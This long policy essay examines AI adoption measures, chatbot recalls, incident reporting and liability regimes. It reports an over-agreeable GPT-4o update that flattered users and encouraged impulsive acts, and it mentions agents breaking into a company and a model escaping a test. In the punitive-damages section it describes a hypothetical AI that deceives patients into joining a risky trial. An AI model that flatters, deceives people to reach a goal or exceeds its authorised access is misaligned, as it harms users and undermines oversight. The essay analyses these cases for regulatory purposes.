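Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that AI would be harder to regulate if people adopted it before regulators could intervene. About 1.2 billion people now use ChatGPT every week, so a fault in it can reach a large number of people over a weekend. Yet AI still assists with only a small share of American working hours. People who disagree about how fast AI is spreading are often using different measures, such as the number of users or the share of working hours.

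### What counts as adoption

People who have access to an AI agent may never use it. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its "dots" to subscribers on the $20-a-month plan, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Dots are agents that run all the time and act without a prompt. They watch a user's e-mail and calendar, browse websites, and pay for purchases once the user confirms. More than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT across all plans, and companies with Enterprise accounts get dots by default.

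Counting users is better, although someone who asks ChatGPT one question a week counts as much as someone who talks to it all day. OpenAI told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (*OpenAI*) that ChatGPT had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in two months. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reports from a national survey that 54.6% of US adults under 65 used generative AI in 2025, up ten percentage points in a year.

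Estimates of how many companies use AI depend heavily on the wording of the question. The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and roughly 10% said yes in 2025. It then began asking about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 18%, mostly because of the new question.

Intensity is how much people use AI, such as the share of their working hours in which they use it. Consequential use is use where a mistake could seriously hurt someone. No regular survey tracks consequential use, and the best available figures come from the developers.

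| Measure | Recent figure |
|---|---|
| Availability | Dots open to everyone on ChatGPT's $20 plan |
| Number of users | 1.2 billion people a week for ChatGPT |
| Intensity | AI assists with 6.3% of American work hours |
| Consequential use | 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health |

### The evidence for slow adoption

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new technologies spread over decades because people and organisations take time to change. Their main historical example is electricity, which did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned whole factories around production lines. They also had to hire and train workers differently, because the new layouts gave workers more autonomy.

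The essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A later version of that study, *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024), found that 27% of employed people had used it for work in the previous week, but only 10% had used it every workday.

The share of work hours assisted by AI has since grown, from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which reports the same economists' survey data. The 4.1% is above the essay's range for about the same date, so the two sources must measure hours differently. Comparing the essay's 0.5% with 6.3% would therefore greatly exaggerate the growth.

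According to the blog's figures, AI-assisted work hours grew by about half in less than two years, mostly because more workers used AI. The share who had used it for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. If these workers put in average hours, AI assisted with about 15% of their time in 2024 and 16% in 2026, so the typical user relied on it only slightly more.

AI is also used in most occupations, but usually by a minority of workers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that in 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. Only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it, according to a St. Louis Fed summary. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will change work gradually.

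### Why hours are a poor measure of danger

Someone who spends six hours a week using AI to tidy meeting notes adds far more to the hours figure than someone who asks once whether it is safe to stop taking epilepsy medicine, but the second person is in much more danger. The man with bromism needed only one piece of information to start replacing his salt with bromide, although he kept taking it for three months.

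The most useful measure for safety would combine how many people use AI for consequential tasks with how often and how badly it fails at them. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise hours of use because much of their essay is about jobs and economic growth, and a tool that people use for a few minutes a week will not transform either. People who think AI is spreading unusually fast emphasise the number of users. That number is closer to a measure of exposure, but it counts someone who asks for a poem the same as someone who asks about a drug dose.

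Narayanan and Kapoor discuss consequential use in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They point out that most doctors in one survey used AI, but that this use included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor credit malpractice liability, professional codes and medical-device rules with keeping doctors careful.

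A patient using AI at home faces none of those restraints. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had seen less of a year earlier. In the November 2026 interview, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT as a consumer product, listed health and finance among the subjects that users had taken up over the past year. So people seem to have adopted AI quickly for some consequential decisions, even though hospitals and other institutions have been slow. If private decisions about health count as consequential tasks, this weakens the essay's position, since in April 2025 it reported no sign of rapid adoption in such tasks.

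### Is AI more like electricity or a smartphone?

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow adoption because they chose to compare AI with slow technologies. Their essay suggests that people may have adopted AI more slowly than personal computers, if we account for cost and hours of use. She thinks better comparisons are social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off within years. She also argues that surveys of adults miss companies that use AI directly through their own software, and probably the heaviest individual users.

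Her list is reasonable for a chatbot, which needs no new wiring or factory and runs on phones people already own. Historical data also suggest that adoption has sped up. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* estimates that a technology took about 40 years to reach 70% of American households in 1900 but about 17 years in 2000. AI is probably spreading even faster than this trend would predict, according to the same paper.

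Narayanan and Kapoor had answered a similar argument before she wrote. They criticise a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much faster than Facebook or Instagram. A chatbot is useful on the first day, whereas people get little use from a social network until their friends join. The chart also includes Spotify, which at first required an invitation. Two months is also long enough for curious people to try an app but not to change how they work. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users.

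That slowdown did not last. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users by April 2025 and about 800 million that October. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that the ChatGPT app reached a billion monthly users in three years, while Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took five to eight. Wider smartphone ownership may explain part of the difference. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had planned.

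Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of the point about speed. They write that new technologies used to become available gradually, so people had time to learn about them before they could afford them. Someone might use the internet at work or at a friend's house for years before buying a computer. Developers now release new AI abilities to everyone at once, which removes that learning period. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made adoption only slightly faster, though it feels much faster.

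The right comparison therefore depends on what one wants to predict. Electricity is a better guide to how quickly a hospital will reorganise its wards around AI, while the smartphone better indicates how quickly its patients will start asking a chatbot for advice. Product-safety regulators have to plan for the patients' faster adoption. Even oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that institutions will adopt AI slowly, but her main complaint is that slow adoption doesn't make a technology normal.

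### A rare problem among a billion users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users then, as The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes:

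0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

With today's 1.2 billion users, the same share would mean 1.8 million people a week, but the share may have changed since.

This number measures exposure, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Most of these users may have been in distress before they opened it, and some may have got better help from it than they would have found elsewhere.

The estimate is uncertain. OpenAI warns that detecting such rare conversations means tolerating some false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, a third of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. It could also miss people who hide their intentions. The weekly figures can't be added up to get a yearly total, since many people may appear in several weeks.

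Estimating harm from exposure requires knowing how often ChatGPT's replies made things worse. If they did so for one in 1,000 of the people in the October estimate, a rate invented here for illustration, 1,200 people would be harmed every week. At the same rates, a small chatbot with 100,000 users would have 150 people at risk each week and would harm someone about once every seven weeks. Its developer might never notice, and nobody would call it a public-health problem.

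Each user faces the same risk from both chatbots, and total benefits grow with the number of users, as total harms do. But the larger developer has much more reason to pay for a safeguard, because one repair would protect many more people. Delay would also harm more people, another 1,200 in the invented example for each extra week OpenAI took to find and fix the fault.

OpenAI reported that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. In more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, automated graders judged 91% of the new model's replies satisfactory, up from 77% for the August version. Because the tests were so difficult, the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. Still, the company had been supplying the weaker version for weeks, and outsiders had no way to measure the improvement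 in real conversations.

When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate ChatGPT's replies on mental-health subjects, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. A regulator that set a maximum fault rate would first have to decide what counts as a fault, and many borderline replies would still be in dispute.

### How a recall works

Take an electric heater that sometimes overheats. An American recall usually goes like this:

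1. Customers complain, shops accept returns, and perhaps a fire investigator contacts the maker.
2. The maker examines the damaged heaters, reproduces the fault and uses serial numbers to work out which batches have it.
3. It reports the hazard to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household goods. The law gives it 24 hours once it has information that reasonably points to a substantial hazard.
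4. Shops stop selling the heater, and the maker publicly offers a repair, a replacement or a refund.
5. Owners hear about the recall and send the heater back or stop using it. Many never do, often because the maker doesn't know who they are.
6. The maker and the agency check whether the remedy worked and how many heaters are still in use.

A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, and people use it over the internet. Steps four and five are much easier for a hosted model because the developer never hands over a copy. The developer can replace a faulty version with an earlier one, which users get the next time they type something. They don't have to register, read a notice or return anything.

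The developer can also look for faults in the conversations, which is how OpenAI produced its 0.15% estimate. A heater manufacturer has nothing comparable, but it can inspect a burnt heater. A chatbot developer rarely finds out what a user did after closing the app. In the bromide case, the doctors knew the injury but did not have the conversation, and OpenAI had no reason to connect any conversation with a patient in hospital. Effective monitoring would have to link injuries to conversations without giving the developer access to everyone's medical records.

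Quick replacement also has a drawback for injured people. If the developer deletes the old version, nobody can test it later for defects, whereas a lawyer can keep a recalled heater as evidence for years.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an over-agreeable version of GPT-4o is one of the best-documented recalls of a chatbot. That version flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the version got through testing.

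OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new signal probably encouraged flattery. It also weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. It thinks each change looked helpful by itself but the combination may have caused the problem.

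Before release, OpenAI ran several kinds of checks:

- Standard tests of ability and behaviour generally produced good results.
- Safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users and on a few high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests that decided whether to release the model measured flattery.
- Expert testers talked to the model, and some said that it felt slightly off. None of them specifically reported flattery.
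- A small group of users tried the new version in an A/B test, in which some people get the new version and others keep the old one. Those who got the new one seemed to like it.

OpenAI released the update despite its testers' doubts because users had responded well, a decision the company has since called wrong. Customer satisfaction with a conversational product can be a sign that the product flatters people, so the A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault. It measured whether people liked the replies, and a flattering model is likely to do well on that measure.

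OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first repair came three days after the release began, and the withdrawal was complete after about five.

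That is fast compared with car recalls, but many people may still have used the faulty version in those few days, since ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. It promised to tell users about future changes, test specifically for flattery, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the numbers looked good, though no product-safety authority required any of this.

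The update's fault was also unusually easy to notice, because it affected ordinary conversations with many people. A fault that caused dangerous advice for one user in a million would still affect 500 people a week, but each case would look isolated. A developer might need months to see a pattern, if it saw one at all.

The withdrawal also did not settle whether the earlier version was safe. OpenAI restored that version, which flattered people less than the one it withdrew, and it remained in use for months. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI, died on 11 April, before the update came out. Several other lawsuits also make excessive agreement part of their case against ChatGPT.

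Customers can also make it harder to withdraw a product. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that it brought the older model back for paying users within days. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed that autumn after the backlash against GPT-5. Unlike most buyers of a heater that overheats, someone who has become attached to a chatbot may want to keep the version that is bad for them, and a company that loses customers by removing it has a commercial reason to wait.

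### Models that people can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers without contacting the developer again.

Suppose a developer discovers that its downloadable model recommends dangerous doses for children. It can take down its own copy, ask platforms such as Hugging Face to remove theirs, publish a warning and release a corrected version. But it can't change or delete the copies people already have. Discussing the GPT-4o case, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of open-source models that "you can't roll these things back". The developer may not know who has copies, because users can pass them on, and companies may have retrained the model and released it under a different name.

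Heater recalls also leave many faulty products in people's homes. Those heaters eventually break, but anyone can keep making perfect copies of a model's weights. The Commission can order a developer to recall a general-purpose model in the EU, but if thousands of people have already downloaded the weights, the order would mostly stop the developer and large platforms from distributing them further.

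Downloadable models have some safety advantages after release. Independent researchers can test them without the developer's permission, and a court can examine the exact version that caused an injury. A hospital that uses one knows that it won't change unexpectedly. But because a developer has little chance to correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights, a regulator could require more testing beforehand. That would depart from ordinary product law, which usually holds a faulty product to the same standard whether or not its maker can recall it. It would also conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for open release and their doubts about testing in advance.

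### Slow regulators and fast releases

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Regulators have usually worked much more slowly:

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| From the Model T Ford (1908) to the US law that created national car-safety standards (1966) | 58 years |
| From 23andMe's first talks with the FDA (2008) to the order to stop marketing its tests (2013) | 5 years |
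| Writing many major US federal rules, according to Marchant and Stevens | 6 to 8 years |
| Average gap between major GPT-4o updates | 10 weeks |

At that pace, a developer could update a model about 30 times while an agency wrote one rule. In the Persuasion interview, Narayanan said AI's effects would not arrive in a year or two, so there was no need to "throw out our entire existing playbook".

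The table may make regulators look worse than they are, because a rule can cover every version of a model. If an agency required every developer to test for flattery, keep old versions and report injuries, those duties would apply to the thirtieth update as well as the first. The long delays mostly come before an agency has the power to act. Once it has that power, it can act quickly, as California's DMV did when it suspended Cruise's permits within about three weeks of a crash.

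Faster recall powers would not help with a fault that takes years to discover. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx for about five years before withdrawing it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common, so no single one could be traced to the drug. The decisive evidence came from a trial that compared Vioxx with a placebo.

Proving that a chatbot makes suicide more likely would pose the same problem. Developers already assign people to different versions in A/B tests, so they have part of what such a trial needs. But they would have to track users' health, with consent, instead of their clicks, and a large enough study could take longer than ten weeks. The developer might have replaced both versions by the time it ended, though the results would still be useful if the newer model behaved the same way.

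### Reporting injuries after release

The EU AI Act has two reporting systems for products already in use. Under the first, a company that supplies a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to the national authority where they happened, within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or 10 days if someone has died. It must also run a monitoring programme, investigate the incident and correct the fault. An organisation that discovers a serious incident while using the system must tell the supplier at once. The EU has postponed the main duties for listed high-risk systems until December 2027, so in practice this reporting system covers little yet.

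The second applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice suggests the same 10-day limit for reporting a death. Unlike the break-ins during testing, a user's suicide or poisoning is clearly among the harms the Act lists, because its definition of a serious incident includes those that lead "directly or indirectly" to death or serious harm to health.

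It is hard to decide whether the chatbot led to the injury. The developer judges this first, and it has reason to be cautious about admitting a link that a family's lawyers could later use in court. The developer also has to learn about the injury. The Act lets anyone complain to a national authority, but it does not require doctors or coroners to ask about chatbots. Because the definition covers only harm that has occurred, withdrawing the GPT-4o update would not in itself have required OpenAI to report it.

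In the United States, drug companies must tell the FDA about serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them. Makers of household goods have 24 hours to report potentially dangerous defects to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. No similar federal rule requires companies to report injuries linked to general chatbots.

States have filled only a little of this gap. California's SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, while its SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That is another measure of exposure, and a high number could mean either that many users are in danger or that the chatbot is good at recognising those who are. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can also demand information, and in September 2025 it ordered seven companies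 to explain how they monitor companion chatbots for harm to children. The agency decides on each inquiry separately, so these inquiries do not provide a steady flow of reports.

A federal reporting rule could borrow from the one for self-driving cars and correct its main weakness, the lack of mileage figures. The chatbot equivalent of mileage would be the number of conversations about medicines, self-harm and other dangerous subjects. OpenAI's October 2025 estimate shows that a developer can produce at least rough figures for such conversations. Reports would also have to come from hospitals and families, since they often know about an injury before the developer does.

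## Misuse, shared harms and losses too large to pay

Better reporting would still leave many victims without a useful claim. Someone who loses money to a phishing email is unlikely to learn which model wrote it. A town whose residents no longer trust the news has no injury to show a court. And a company that causes a trillion dollars of damage can't pay for it. Courts had trouble with these kinds of harm long before AI, so they count against the normal-technology view only if AI has made them much harder to deal with.

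### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model can't tell a phishing email from a marketing one also applies to whole attacks. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe an attacker who uses AI to read social media profiles, pick out people who have posted personal details, and write each of them a message. These are ordinary office tasks, and the plan that combines them into an attack exists only in the attacker's own software. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model.

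A model could judge a user's intent better with more information about them, but giving it personal information would create a new target for thieves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training a model to refuse harmful requests deters casual criminals. But a model that refuses all work on software flaws is useless to the people who repair them, and a determined attacker can train one that doesn't refuse.

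The argument is sound for a single request. But the developer of a hosted model can look for patterns across conversations. If someone uses one account to request 5,000 friendly messages to employees of the same bank, the pattern is suspicious even though each message is harmless. Other requests are recognizable as misuse without further context, such as one for a sexual image of a named classmate. Developers can therefore prevent some misuse, and a court could reasonably ask why a developer failed to do so.

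### Who should pay for misuse?

John Wentworth (2023), an AI safety researcher, would usually make the designer pay for harm from misuse. His *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* tells a story about an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the wheels as they landed, because the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. A small rubber wheel on one lever solved the problem. He reasons that when a great many people use a product, some will certainly misuse it, by accident or on purpose, and only the designer can reduce the total amount of misuse.

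Wentworth stresses that liability is not a ban. If car makers had to pay for every accident, they would raise prices to cover the cost and look for cheap ways to reduce it. The maker of an image generator would likewise charge a little more, license celebrities' faces and block its worst users. His historical example is workers' compensation, which made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of fault. Employers then fitted safety devices to their machines, and accident rates fell.

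But most injured workers were careless rather than malicious. One of Wentworth's readers objected that a criminal can change tactics to get around a safeguard, whereas a careless pilot doesn't try to defeat a rubber wheel. Another pointed out that the victim can sometimes prevent a crime more easily than the maker can, since it is easier to put an heirloom in a vault than to make a backpack that can't carry stolen goods. In reply, Wentworth proposed that the maker compensate the victim and then sue the culprit. This would matter most when the culprit can't pay, as after a mass shooting.

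American law is far from that position. The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a 2005 federal law protects gun makers from liability for crimes committed with their products.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) argues for a similar liability shield for AI developers. A power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Ball expects AI to become part of almost everything people do, so without a shield, developers would be liable for harm in nearly every kind of activity.

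He also worries that claimants will sue whoever has the most money. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he imagines a struggling company that tells its AI sales agent to be more aggressive, and the agent then defames a competitor. A startup built the agent, and a third firm developed the model. The competitor would probably sue the model's developer, even if that firm was the least to blame.

Under Ball's plan, the government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers each year. A developer that opted in and met the standards would be shielded from injury claims over its customers' misuse, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the government revoked a body's licence, every developer it had certified would lose this protection, which should discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. *Liability for Misuse of Models*,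 a post about the plan, quotes Ball's suggestion that the shield could weaken or end above a threshold such as $500 million in property damage.

Ball's comparison with utilities has two weaknesses. First, a model may write a fraudster's words, not just carry them as a phone company does. Second, Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with such protection are among the most heavily regulated in America, whereas AI developers could decline to join his scheme and continue as before. But the shield would not have helped OpenAI against Hugging Face. Ball wrote in 2025 that if a model escaped from a test and defrauded people, its developer should probably be liable.

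Neither rule suits every kind of misuse. Under Sharkey's test of who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, responsibility would often fall on the developer for fake intimate images and on email providers for phishing. The same issue arose with gun makers and phone companies before AI. It is harder to resolve for downloadable models, because their developers can't monitor for abuse or block abusers. Ball thinks liability for misuse would in practice make these developers pay no matter how careful they had been.

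### How much AI helps with biology and hacking

The case for restricting a model is stronger if it lets people do damage they couldn't do without it. Researchers call this extra ability uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a real laboratory.

They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

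Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. AI may have helped with individual steps. For example, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, though chance could explain the difference. A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

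These results are only mildly reassuring. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real attack harder, but the participants were beginners, and developers have released much stronger models since it ended in August 2025.

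The evidence on hacking is more worrying. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company in July 2026 while their usual safety filters were off. A criminal who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A hacker also needs no laboratory. But defenders can use the same tools. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed human experts for years, and they became a standard part of computer security even though anyone can download them.

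### The argument over extraordinary powers

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, Narayanan and Kapoor returned to misuse in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who agrees that AI is changing work slowly but thinks its dangers are abnormal, because models develop abilities their developers did not expect. He thinks this justifies extraordinary rules, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

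Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using a new tool. They accept that AI might help attackers more than defenders for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also think restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run.

They consider a government measure more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

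- It restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before there is evidence of it.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

They object mainly that such measures would have to keep growing. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because making them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and rivals can match a new model within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to control downloadable models, online access to capable ones and perhaps even what researchers publish. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing it. The government later dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption made online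 banking possible.

They would rather spend on resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people who report security flaws. But they admit that this requires many public bodies to work together, and that the US government has a poor record of coordinating them. A restriction that gives defenders only a few months is most valuable when they are unprepared. They come close to accepting this, since they regard voluntary testing before release as a fairly modest measure that could give defenders time.

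Their list also covers some ordinary product rules. American pharmacies must keep certain cold medicines behind the counter and limit how much each customer buys, because some people use an ingredient in them to make methamphetamine. That rule restricts millions of people who have done nothing wrong, yet Congress passed it in the normal way and few people would call it extraordinary. A similar law for AI, such as a duty to watch for accounts that request thousands of phishing messages, would not require emergency powers.

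### Harms that everyone shares

Narayanan and Kapoor think that if AI is a normal technology, its most important risks are harms such as entrenched discrimination, loss of social trust, polluted public information and a declining free press, rather than catastrophes. Lawsuits can address these harms only when someone can show a loss of their own.

According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for more than $110 million because an AI summary in the search results included a false claim that the state's attorney general had sued the company. The company says customers cancelled contracts and it lost $25 million in sales in 2024. But if the same software gave a million voters a slightly false picture of an election, none of them could sue, because the law gives nobody a claim for the spread of misinformation, as Weil points out.

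Discrimination is a partial exception, because job applicants can sue an employer that treats them unfairly. But applicants usually see only their own rejection, and the harm is visible only when someone examines all the applications together. In the earlier example, a chatbot shortlisted 100 of 500 men and 70 of 500 women. At the men's rate, 30 more women would have made the list, but nobody can tell which 30.

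Unhealthy dependence is similar. A family can sue over a death, but someone who gradually loses sleep and friends because of a chatbot has little basis for a lawsuit.

Leaded petrol caused the same problem. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. In 1924, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning, and several cities and states quickly but temporarily suspended sales. Exhaust then spread lead to almost everyone, but no child could show which company's petrol the lead came from, and the effect on each child was usually small.

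Suppose, with invented figures, that lead exposure cost each of a million children $3,000 in later earnings. The total loss would be $3 billion, but no family would spend $100,000 on a lawsuit to recover $3,000. Combining the claims would spread the legal costs, but the families would still have to show how much of the lead came from each company.

Legislation eventually solved the problem that lawsuits had not. The Clean Air Act of 1970 gave the US government stronger powers over fuel, and regulators began reducing the lead in petrol that decade. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990, and leaded petrol for road cars became illegal in 1996. A limit on the lead in each gallon is a product standard, so product regulation did work, but about 50 years after the refinery deaths.

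So AI did not create this gap either, and existing kinds of law can sometimes fill it. But regulators cannot measure trust the way they could measure lead in petrol and in blood, and in the United States a limit on misleading words would face a First Amendment challenge. American legislators have had more success with narrow rules, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers fake intimate images. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* calls the result a patchwork and suggests building rules around the interests that AI threatens, such as privacy and equality, whatever the technology.

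### When the damage exceeds the company

Very large losses are a different problem, because the victims may have a valid claim against a company that can't pay it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company has $10 billion in assets and runs a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage.

| | For society | For the company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $1 trillion | $10 billion |
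| Average loss per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Yearly saving from halving the risk | $500 million | $5 million |

A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk is a bargain for society, but it would cost the company 20 times what the company saves. Weil explains that once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to care whether the damage gets worse. Ball disagrees with Weil about liability for misuse but makes a similar point in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He thinks managers tend to put such risks aside because the costs are so extreme.

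The largest AI companies could pay far more than $10 billion, so the problem is worse for smaller developers. Executives may also fear disgrace or prison, which the table leaves out.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Ordinary software can also cause damage far beyond what its maker will pay. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand.

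The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it. CrowdStrike's revenue in its previous financial year was about $3 billion. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million, but CrowdStrike said their contract limited its liability to less than $10 million, which is less than 2% of Delta's loss. In 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim for gross negligence, to which the limit might not apply.

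CrowdStrike's contracts might let it avoid paying for most of the losses without going bankrupt. Ball notes that software companies usually supply their products "as-is" and disclaim liability, which American courts long ago stopped makers of physical goods from doing. These terms bind only the customer, so anyone else hurt by the software could still sue.

The outage shows that a single mistake in widely used software can hurt thousands of businesses at once, even without AI. A mistake in a shared AI model could do the same, and slightly wrong answers are harder to notice than a crashed computer.

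### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil wants companies to pay for very large risks before a disaster happens. He would apply strict liability to the development of the most advanced AI, as American courts already do to blasting with dynamite. He would also have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been much worse.

His example is an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives people into joining, and some of them become ill. Compensation would cover their injuries, but not the risk of releasing a system that deceives people to reach its goal. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each patient's punitive damages, S:

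S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the average harm to expect from disasters too large to compensate.
- CP is the patient's own compensation, and CT is the total compensation to expect for all the smaller harms.
- EP measures how much the precautions that would have protected this patient would also reduce the risk of disaster. EA is the average of that measure across all the smaller harms.

For the company in the table, N is about $1 billion. If one patient's injury accounts for $2 million of the $20 million in expected compensation, the patient's share of N is a tenth, or $100 million. If protecting that patient would have done only a fifth as much as average to prevent a disaster, the award falls to $20 million.

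The award depends heavily on the estimated chance of disaster, which nobody can check. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 produces an award of $100 million, but 1 in 100 would make it $1 billion and 1 in 100,000 would make it $1 million. Weil hopes that tests of AI models will narrow the range of estimates, but he expects juries to choose among those of experts who disagree.

American courts would probably also reject an award of that size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The ratio is 50 to 1 in the example and was less than 5 to 1 in the Tesla Autopilot case. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages.

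The proposal also needs enough near misses. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every disaster, punitive damages can cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten, the damages probably can't deter the worst risks. In that case he would consider requiring approval before release, as for drugs. Someone must also be willing to sue. The Hugging Face attack looks like the sort of near miss Weil has in mind, but the company that suffered it chose not to sue.

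### The nuclear scheme

Nuclear power posed this problem in the 1950s. Private insurers would offer only about $60 million of cover for each plant, far less than an accident might cost, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without more cover. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the US government promised another $500 million and capped the industry's liability.

The industry now pays for the extra cover itself. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every owner of a large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. Congress can decide how to pay for any costs above that total.

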